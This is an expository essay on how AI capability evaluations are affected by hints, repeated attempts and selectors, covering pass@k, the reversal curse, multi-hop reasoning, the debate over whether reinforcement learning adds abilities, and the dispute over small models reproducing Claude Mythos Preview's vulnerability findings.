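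Unlike worked examples in a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may act differently. Villuri and colleagues leave open how it affects the cut-off. An evaluator could make the same comparison before and after fine-tuning, using tasks that were not among the fine-tuning examples. If accuracy rises but the ranking hardly changes, the fine-tuning has probably revealed knowledge the model already had. If the ranking also improves a lot, the fine-tuning may have taught the model something new or made stored information easier to retrieve, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the ranking alone.

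Sometimes a model fails a task because it lacks one bit of information. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, a model with four billion parameters ranked almost every pair the wrong way round in one version of the prompt. Swapping its two letters would have made it a good judge of logical arguments. If a few examples led the model to swap the letters itself, they would have taught it only what the letters mean, since it could already tell the arguments apart.

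### Facts that work in only one direction

In a well-known experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model trained on such sentences was no more likely to produce the right name from the description than random words. Whether the model "can" connect Barrington with her film therefore depends on which of the two the question mentions.

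Later work traced part of the problem to how models learn. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing passages, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their usual order. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

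Calderon and colleagues now regard the reversal curse as a failure of recall. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. But when the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the connection in both directions.

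However, the list may have helped in another way. A model asked which band first played at the Boardwalk can go through the listed bands and recall where each one first played, which requires the connection only in the direction it learned. Wikipedia facts may also appear in the opposite order elsewhere in the training text, which was impossible for Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. The newer results therefore do not show that the 2023 models had stored both directions.

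### Combining two stored facts

A model may also store two facts and fail to combine them. To answer "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", it has to recall who directed the film and then when that person was born. Researchers call each step a hop. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open-weight models on questions like this and required them to answer immediately. It used only questions for which the model had answered every hop correctly when asked it separately.

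The three models answered between 37 and 64 per cent of two-hop questions correctly from memory. When the facts were in the prompt, with invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts, all three answered every two-hop question correctly. No model answered more than 12 per cent of four-hop questions correctly from memory. The best two-hop model would have got about 26 per cent right if it had a 64 per cent chance of making each of the three connections in a four-hop chain, so longer chains are even harder than the two-hop results suggest.

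The question specifies which facts are needed, so the model does not have to work out which ones are relevant. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies of models' internal workings. These studies found that a model often retrieves the first, linking fact, such as the director's name, but does not use it in its later layers. This differs from the failures in *Inside-Out*, where the models did not produce the fact at all.

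A model may answer a multi-hop question correctly without combining the separate facts involved. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because her name and the country often appear together in its training text. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. Detkov and colleagues removed chains of facts in which Wikidata, the database they used, directly linked entities that were not neighbours in the chain.

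*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids such shortcuts by fine-tuning models on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. An evaluator who tested only pairs of invented facts would have wrongly concluded that these models always needed to write out the steps to combine facts.

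The ability also varies widely between models. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results for questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. When answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 was right on 31 and 7 per cent.

All these figures are for models that had to answer without writing anything first. If a model is allowed to write "Steven Spielberg directed Jaws" before answering, the first fact becomes part of its prompt, and models combine facts much more reliably when they are in the prompt.

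## Many attempts and the choice among them

An evaluator can give a model repeated attempts as well as room to reason. The archive agent succeeds in 4 runs out of 100, but someone who can run it all day will probably get the archive open. Whether that counts as the agent's ability depends partly on who or what identifies the successful attempt.

### What pass@k counts

The standard measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators do not know p, however, and using the observed success rate instead gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore collect n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

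1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts and the evaluator wants pass@3. There are 120 groups of three attempts, and 56 of them contain neither success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. The simpler formula gives 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all problems in the benchmark.

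A program can have a high pass@k without any knowledge of the task. Suppose a program guesses a four-digit code at random and may repeat guesses. Its pass@1 is 0.0001, but its pass@10,000 is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.63. The program will open a lock that allows 10,000 tries more often than not, because the lock opens when the right code comes up. If the lock jams after three wrong codes, the program's chance of opening it is about 3 in 10,000.

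The lock acts as a selector, which is whoever or whatever picks the right option from those a system has produced or could try. The system itself, an automatic check, a user or an evaluator can also be the selector. Many tasks have nothing like the lock. A doctor who receives fifty different diagnoses from a model, one of them correct, still has to find out what is wrong with the patient. A flawed proof can look like a sound one until somebody checks it.

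Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score a system would get if an oracle that knew the tests picked the best of its k attempts. They also measured performance without the oracle, because a code-completion tool should show a programmer only one suggestion. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7 per cent of 164 programming problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem and tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5 per cent. When they instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 per cent. Using the model's own probabilities to choose therefore gained only about 7 percentage points over a single attempt, compared with about 40 from using the tests.

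A better way of choosing can raise a score even if the candidates stay the same. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes a system for ARC, a set of visual puzzles. The system may submit at most two answers to a puzzle, and it scores each candidate on several altered versions of that puzzle. Multiplying the resulting probabilities gave a final score of 71.6 per cent, while averaging them gave 66.6 per cent.

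The best settings also depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models scored highest on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and more varied attempts help when only one has to succeed. An evaluator who measures pass@100 with the best settings for a single attempt will therefore underestimate it.

### Correct answers that nobody picks out

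*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 10,000 attempts per problem. It distinguishes coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, from precision, how often a selector can identify the correct attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix bugs in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43 per cent.

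More attempts do not always raise coverage. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27 per cent coverage on maths problems with one attempt to 57 per cent with 10,000, but no Pythia model solved any problem from a set of programming contests. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. Guessing may also have played a part, because a model is much more likely to guess a short numerical answer than a working program.

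For maths problems, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer: a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, a reward model, which is trained to score answers, and a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent, while the largest improvement by any selector was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

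Voting fails because an answer that comes up in 1 per cent of attempts does not win a vote. The reward model might have done better, because the correct attempts usually contained evidence that they were correct. Brown and colleagues read 105 pieces of reasoning that led to correct answers on easier maths problems, and found more than 90 per cent of them sound. The system's output therefore contained the information needed to solve the task, but no part of the system recognised it. These results are for 2024 models and selectors, and better selectors would narrow the gap.

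Automatic checks can be wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results for the same solution. In the programming contests, 35 of 122 problems came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

Attempts also cost money, so comparing systems at the same number of attempts, k, is not always fairest. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62 per cent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70 per cent for $51. METR (2026) usually compares agents at a fixed amount of spending. It considers this sufficient for most purposes if scores level off at a fairly low cost, but less useful if they are still rising when spending is high.

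### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Researchers have also used pass@k to study what training adds to a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes solutions to many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Models trained this way solve many more problems on the first attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained models also solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) could not.

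The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones. But a model that learned from solutions written by a stronger model did better than its base model at every k.

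Yue and colleagues measured something close to what Schwarz calls the effective reading of "can". They assumed a perfect selector because they wanted to know what a model could solve, not how useful it would be in practice. On their account, the training makes some of these abilities more transparent, since the model produces the solution at once and nobody has to find it among hundreds of failures.

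Yue and colleagues recognised that a base model might reach correct answers by guessing. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is almost impossible because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. In maths, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME24, a much harder competition, it had one for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case.

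*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replied that pass@k gives base models too much credit for correct answers with faulty reasoning. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. When another language model judged the reasoning, a trained model scored higher than its base model at every K up to 1,024.

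They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's attempts reason soundly, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and faulty reasoning 10 per cent of the time. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Attempts with sound reasoning earn 0.64 more than this on average, and those with faulty reasoning earn 0.16 less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The base model may already have reasoned soundly on these maths problems in some attempts. The solutions that Yue and colleagues read suggest that it did so at least once on most of them, although they checked only about thirty.

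### Requiring a minimum success rate

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of guessing. In a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 values, a base model solved every problem when it had 8,192 attempts. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. If model A succeeds half the time on every problem, and model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At τ = 0.2, A covers all the problems and B covers half. At τ = 0.8, A covers none and B still covers half.

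Pass@k can be calculated from these values. If G(τ) is the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ.

This is a weighted average of G over all possible thresholds. For k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. For k = 256, thresholds below 1 per cent have about 92 per cent of the weight, so the score mostly reflects whether a model ever succeeds rather than how reliably it succeeds.

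Dragoi and colleagues then compared models on five types of maths problem that differed from those in training. The base model solved 14.9 per cent of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1 per cent in at least four-fifths. For the best of the trained models, the figures were 33.6 and 23.3 per cent. On the probability problems, the base model led only when the required success rate (τ) was very low, and it had lost much of its coverage by τ = 0.025.

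The right success-rate threshold depends on who or what selects among the attempts. A company that uses a model without checking its results might require 80 per cent or more. An attacker who can test thousands of attempts automatically may need only one success in a thousand, and a high threshold would hide that risk.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, uses an even stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts has a pass@3 of 1, because any three attempts include a success, but a pass^3 of 56/120, or 0.47. *StructureClaw* (2026), which tests agents on structural engineering, does not report pass@3 because this "would reward retrying". It runs each task three times and reports whether the agent succeeded always, sometimes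 or never.

### The debate in 2026

Some of the evidence that base models overtake trained ones is weaker than it first looked. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Yang required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead of its base model at some smaller k and behind it at some larger k. Only one model met this condition, and only narrowly, and none did after Yang corrected for testing several models at once.

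Part of the problem was the limit on answer length. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6 per cent of its attempts, compared with 12.2 per cent for a trained version. Cut-off answers count as wrong, so a tight limit can hide solutions that the base model would have reached. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new problems, two small trained models did fall behind their base model, somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two larger trained models showed no clear loss.

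Yang also found that training can have opposite effects on equally hard problems. A base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Most hard problems became easier, and the losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. In most of these cases, it failed even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to continue from. An evaluator who tests only the trained model may therefore miss a few things that its base model can do, and even a strong hint may not reveal them.

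*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. During training, a model makes only a limited number of attempts at each problem, so a rare correct solution may never come up and earn a reward. The paper's remedy is to keep the model close to its original behaviour on such problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a proof that some loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. In its mathematical model, problems share a set of strategies, and once the strategies are specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must make success less likely on some problem.

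Other results favour reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training provides no signal on problems a model never solves, but argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend what the model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares two versions of a model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. With up to 256 attempts, the version with reinforcement learning solved 96.3 per cent of the problems and the version without it solved 85.7 per cent. The first version solved 33 problems that the second did not, and missed one that the second solved. The second version was still improving at 256 attempts, but each doubling of attempts helped it less than the one before.

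Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities thus seems to depend on the task, the training and the number of attempts. Even the *AuXSpec* result does not rule out that the starting model could have solved the 33 problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would probably fail in all 256.

### An expert who picks the next step

Repeated attempts are a poor way to measure very low success rates. If an agent completes a long task once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who runs it 100 times will almost certainly see only failures. For Google DeepMind's evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Phuong and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent produces N possible continuations, a human expert picks the best, and the agent continues from there.

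The expert is a selector who works during the task instead of at the end. Picking one of N options supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, so with N = 4 the expert supplies at most 2 bits per step. If the agent completes a task after six such choices, it has had up to 12 bits of help. An agent that picked at random would make the same six choices with probability (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096, which is a rough estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding without the expert.

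That estimate is too low if other choices would also have worked. If two of the four continuations at each step lead to success, a random choice works half the time, and the chance of getting through six steps is 1 in 64, which is 64 times the estimate. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found that expert best-of-N severely underestimated success rates on all the tasks they tried. They attribute this to the factor by which the method scales the result down to allow for the expert's help. Underestimates are especially worrying in a test for dangerous capabilities.

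Phuong and colleagues also divided tasks into milestones and started the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) recounts that two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones of one task. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Højmark and colleagues found that this method also underestimates success on many real-world tasks, though less severely. The prepared states may also differ from those an agent would reach by itself.

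### What a hint is worth in bits

The archive example shows why the information in a hint can differ from its effect. The effect can also be expressed in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the success rate rises. A gain of 1 bit means success has become twice as likely.

| Help | Information supplied | Success rate | Factor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4% | 1 | 0 bits |
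| Eight attempts and a selector | At most 3 bits | 28% | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| "One of the files holds the passphrase" | None about which file | 30% | 7.5 | 2.9 bits |
| The name of the file | 10 bits | 95% | 24 | 4.6 bits |

If the attempts are independent and each has a 4 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁸, or about 28 per cent. The archive serves as the selector because it opens only with the right passphrase. Picking one of eight attempts supplies at most 3 bits of information, and the actual gain is slightly less than 3 bits because some groups of eight contain more than one success.

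Naming the file supplies 10 bits but makes success only about 24 times as likely, which is a gain of 4.6 bits. The main reason is that the agent does much better without the name than it would by trying one file at random. That would work at most once in 1,024 runs, but the agent succeeds about 41 times as often, an advantage of 5.4 bits. It therefore needs only part of the information in the name. A further 0.07 bits are missing because the agent still fails in 5 per cent of runs when it knows the file:

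10 − 5.36 − 0.07 = 4.57.

The agent could supply its 5.4 bits without recognising anything, by trying 41 random files in each run. The evaluator can check this by counting the files the agent tries. If the agent tries only three per run, chance would give a success rate of about 0.3 per cent, so a rate of 4 per cent would mean that it can partly tell which files are promising.

The vague hint has the opposite discrepancy. It does not identify which file to open, but it makes success 7.5 times as likely, probably because it prompts the agent to search the files at all. The number of bits in a hint is therefore not an upper limit on how much the hint can help an agent that was not using the information it had.

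The number of bits also depends on what the person giving the hint already knows. A thief who knows that the passphrase is in one of 16 text files needs 4 more bits to name the right one. A thief who knows nothing can instead run the system 74 times without a hint, which would open the archive with a probability of about 95 per cent.

This works only because the thief can tell from the archive which attempt was right. Suppose instead that every passphrase produced a plausible document, but only the right one produced the genuine one. Eight attempts would still include the genuine document 28 per cent of the time, but a thief who could not tell the documents apart and picked one at random would choose the genuine one only 4 per cent of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

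## Finding software flaws with and without being shown where to look

The archive agent gets an immediate signal when it has the right passphrase. Someone who reviews code for security flaws usually gets no such signal, because a faulty line looks much like the sound lines around it. The operating system FreeBSD had a serious flaw for 17 years, although anyone could read its source code. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found this flaw and an even older one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Within two days AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security software, reported that much smaller models could find the same flaws, but it had shown those models where to look.

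### Whole projects and single functions

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe Anthropic's procedure. They put a project's source code and a running copy of the program in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model could read the code, run the program and test its suspicions. The researchers had the model concentrate on a different file in each run so that the runs wouldn't all report the same flaw. The model set the order by rating every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. At the end, another copy of the model checked the reports.

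It took about a thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, to find the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Picking one run out of a thousand supplies at most 10 bits of information. For errors in how a program uses memory, an automatic tool can do much of the picking without any information about where the flaw is, because it detects the error when the program runs.

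According to Anthropic, nobody helped the model find the FreeBSD flaw after the initial request. But people had set up the search. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a critic's blog post, cites an email in which Carlini said he had written the scaffold and built a FreeBSD environment.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, tested how much of this analysis other models could reproduce. He gave each model only the function (a named block of code, often a few dozen lines long) that contained the flaw. Each model received a single request and could not run anything. For FreeBSD, the prompt also explained that the function handles login data from the network and that the sender specifies the length of part of this data. This comes close to describing the flaw, which is that the function copies the data into a fixed-size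 space without checking that it fits. All eight models found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. Understanding it fully requires noticing that certain numbers restart from zero after reaching their maximum, so comparisons between them can give wrong results. Fort told the models in the prompt to consider this "wraparound", but only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had found the FreeBSD flaw, called the code robust.

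Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He says they do not show that open models could find the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish, but adds that a well-designed scaffold would produce the same narrow context without a person's help.

### Flagging sound code as well

Soon after Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran both versions through seven models, up to three times each.

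| Model | Flaw reported in faulty version | Flaw reported in corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

On the faulty code alone, GPT-OSS-20b looks as good as GPT-OSS-120b, but so would a program that reported a flaw in everything. If a model flags faulty code at rate H and sound code at rate F, its report of a flaw multiplies the odds that the code is faulty by H/F. For GPT-OSS-20b, both rates were 1 in these runs, so its reports left the odds unchanged. Over all the models, H was 20/20 and F was 13/19, so a report multiplied the odds by about 1.5, which is roughly half a bit of evidence.

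By Harding and Sharadin's test, GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were not even trying to tell faulty code from sound code, because the added length check never changed their answers. Still, in Fort's first test they worked out roughly how much room was left for the copied data, which a program with a fixed reply could not do. On the corrected version, the most common mistake was to argue that a negative length could get past the new check, but the code stores the length as a number that cannot be negative. The models therefore seem to have recognised a place where this type of flaw could occur, but not whether the code already prevented it. Their answers could help a reviewer decide where to look, but she would still have to work out whether the code there was faulty.

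Another possible explanation is a bias towards reporting flaws, like the bias towards "yes" in the small model that judged logical arguments. Fort suspects that his prompt made the models more likely to report a flaw. A biased model might still be more confident that there is a flaw when it sees the faulty version. An evaluator could check this by showing the model both versions in random order and asking which one is faulty.

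The opposite bias also exists, so an evaluation needs to give both precision (the share of a model's reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of the real flaws that it finds). Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* gives both for a type of flaw that lets users of a website reach other people's data. Mythos had a precision of 80.0 per cent but a recall of only 13.9 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 5 had slightly lower precision, at 76.5 per cent, but much higher recall, at 38.2 per cent. A model that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so Fort's first result means little without the corrected version.

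### Narrowing the search without knowing the answer

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, had already tested models on search areas smaller than a whole project but larger than a single function. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight runs with each of five models. Semgrep asked the models for "the vulnerability", which revealed that there was one. In some runs it named the file, and in others it also narrowed the task to the faulty function.

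Four of the models can be compared directly on FreeBSD (Semgrep's counts for the fifth, DeepSeek R1, are inconsistent). When given the file, they reported the right flaw as their main finding in 2 of 32 runs. When given the function, they did so in 31 of 32 runs, and in 22 of those they also explained part of the mechanism. Claude Opus 4.6 came close even when given the file, naming the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting something else.

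Semgrep concludes that none of the models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", which understates these results. No run in which the model was given the function received full marks, but full marks required the model to state a limit or a size that is not in the function.

On OpenBSD, models given the file named the right function as the main finding in only 1 of 40 runs. When given the function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6-plus usually explained two of the flaw's three parts. The part they missed appears to be the wraparound, which came up in only 4 of 40 runs. Fort's hint had supplied the wraparound.

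In one of those four runs, DeepSeek R1 mentioned all three parts and then concluded that the code was safe. The automatic scoring gave the answer full marks because it contained the right keywords. This is a particularly clear case of unrecognised information, since the model had written down what it needed.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also starts from a named file. Vidoc, another company that sells security software, had the model divide the file into parts and then assigned a separate agent to each part. The prompt for the FreeBSD flaw told an agent to focus on lines 1158 to 1215, part 30 of 42. Those line numbers came from the model's own plan, though they could be mistaken for a hint from a person. Vidoc's published transcript also records that the evaluators supplied no hints about the context.

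With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and the OpenBSD flaw in three out of three runs. It had failed all eight times when Semgrep gave it the whole OpenBSD file. The two companies used different scaffolds and marked the answers differently, but the contrast suggests the model could recognise the flaw once its attention was on the right part of the file. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw.

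Neither model fully identified the known flaw in the cryptographic library wolfSSL. In the closest run, the model found a missing check in the right place but misidentified the rule the code was breaking.

Dividing a file into 42 parts also gives the model 42 chances to report a flaw. Vidoc Security knew which flaw it was looking for and could pick out the right report, but a reviewer who did not know would have to check every report. Vidoc does not say how many reports were false alarms.

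In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection about isolated functions with a simple scanner. A cheap model first writes a security briefing on each file. A second request looks for flaws, using prompts with examples of common memory errors, and several rounds of checks then filter the findings. Starting from the right file, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the corrected version, they correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the corrected function every time in the earlier test, did not flag it in any of its three runs, so its earlier failure was partly due to elicitation. However, these results do not count false alarms about other parts of the file.

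Fort also ran the scanner on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. He reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with the help of coding assistants, and several were real errors that nobody had fixed. The maintainer of the affected code has confirmed one. This is better evidence than the test with isolated functions, because nobody could have told the scanner where these errors were. It does not show that the scanner would find everything Mythos found. Fort's benchmark for the scanner leaves out the OpenBSD flaw, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption software OpenSSL.

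An outside test suggests that sorting the findings is the harder problem. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* applied the scanner to about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and both seemed to miss the known flaw. Gemma 4 31B had hallucinated a length check, but it found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file. GPT-OSS-20b had found the flaw, but the scanner's checks discarded the finding. When clearbluejar repeated these checks, the finding passed in 11 of 14 attempts. An evaluator who ran each model only once would have wrongly concluded that neither could find the flaw.

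False alarms were harder to eliminate. Only one of the 30 findings the scanner accepted from Gemma was a real defect, and it was not the one clearbluejar was looking for. An extra step, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the code, reduced the 30 findings to 5. It also kept the genuine FreeBSD finding in all five trials.

The tests differ in how much the evaluators gave away:

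| Test | Project | File | Function | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Given | Ranked by the model | Not given | Not given |
| Fort, isolated code | Given | Given | Given | Strong hints |
| Semgrep, by file | Given | Given | Not given | Not given |
| Semgrep, by function | Given | Given | Given | Not given |
| Vidoc Security | Given | Given | Chosen from the model's own plan | Not given |
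| Fort, scanner on known flaw | Given | Given | Not given | Common memory errors |
| Fort, scanner on kernel | Given | All files scanned | Not given | Common memory errors |
| clearbluejar | Given | About 50 files given | Not given | Common memory errors |

We can estimate how much information this help supplies. If each of the kernel's 35,000 files were equally likely to contain the flaw, naming the right one would supply about 15 bits. Naming one of the 42 parts of that file would add about 5. Giving the model the function therefore supplies up to 20 bits, twice as many as naming the file with the passphrase. Even clearbluejar's choice of 50 files supplied about 9 bits. The true figures are lower, because many files are obviously unlikely to contain a serious flaw, and the model can rule them out by ranking the files itself.

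### What the two sides were arguing about

Fort concludes that the advantage in finding flaws lies in the system around the model, not in the model. He considers narrowing the search ordinary engineering, which Anthropic also does when it ranks files and assigns an agent to each. On this view, much of the capability is already widespread, and restricting access to one model does little to contain it. Vidoc reaches a similar conclusion.

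Semgrep argues that knowing where to look was the hard part, and that a precise description of a flaw removes the need to search for it. Semgrep's *Mythos* describes how many companies rushed to show that their tools could find the Heartbleed flaw after it became public. It argues that such demonstrations mean little without the rate of false alarms and some evidence that the method works on other flaws.

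Both positions can be correct because they address different questions. Fort's first test measures whether a small model can recognise a flaw once something has directed it to the right function. The answer for FreeBSD is yes, so the model can find that flaw in the effective sense. Semgrep's test with whole files measures whether a model will find the flaw when someone asks it to, which is closer to the transparent sense, and the models mostly did not. A company with a good scaffold and staff to review 40 findings may care only about the first result, while someone with no security training and no scaffold depends on the second. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without such training asked Mythos for serious flaws in the evening and had working results the next morning. AISLE's tests don't show that a small model could do the same.

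The remaining disagreement is whether a scaffold can narrow the search without anyone knowing the answer. Vidoc's plans and Fort's kernel scan suggest that it often can. But we can't tell from either how much Mythos itself adds, because both changed the scaffold along with the model.

To measure how much the model matters, an evaluator has to keep the scaffold the same and change only the model. Carlini and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's own models this way, running each once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275. Mythos's lead was even greater among the more serious crashes. The model therefore matters even when the starting points are the same, though this comparison did not include a small model with a specialised scaffold.

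All the parties had something to gain, so their prompts and run-by-run results deserve more weight than their headlines. Anthropic was describing its own model, and AISLE and Vidoc sell the kind of system that they say matters more than the model. Semgrep recommends that users pick out suspicious code with conventional software before questioning a model about it, which also suits its business. The clearbluejar blogger sells a course on building such scaffolds.

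Retellings of the results soon lost the difference between the two questions. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models, but the passage does not mention the isolated functions. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a smaller model that needs "more scaffolding from the prompter" but is "just as good". That is true only if the scaffolding and the prompter's skill count as part of what the model can do. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies still got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

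### Cybench: the same task with and without guidance

The dispute would have been easier to settle if one evaluator had run the same models with and without guidance and published both scores. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a benchmark that does this. It uses 40 exercises from competitions in which teams break into deliberately flawed systems to retrieve a secret text, called a flag. In unguided mode, the agent receives only the task and some files. In subtask mode, it also receives a series of intermediate questions, the last of which asks for the flag.

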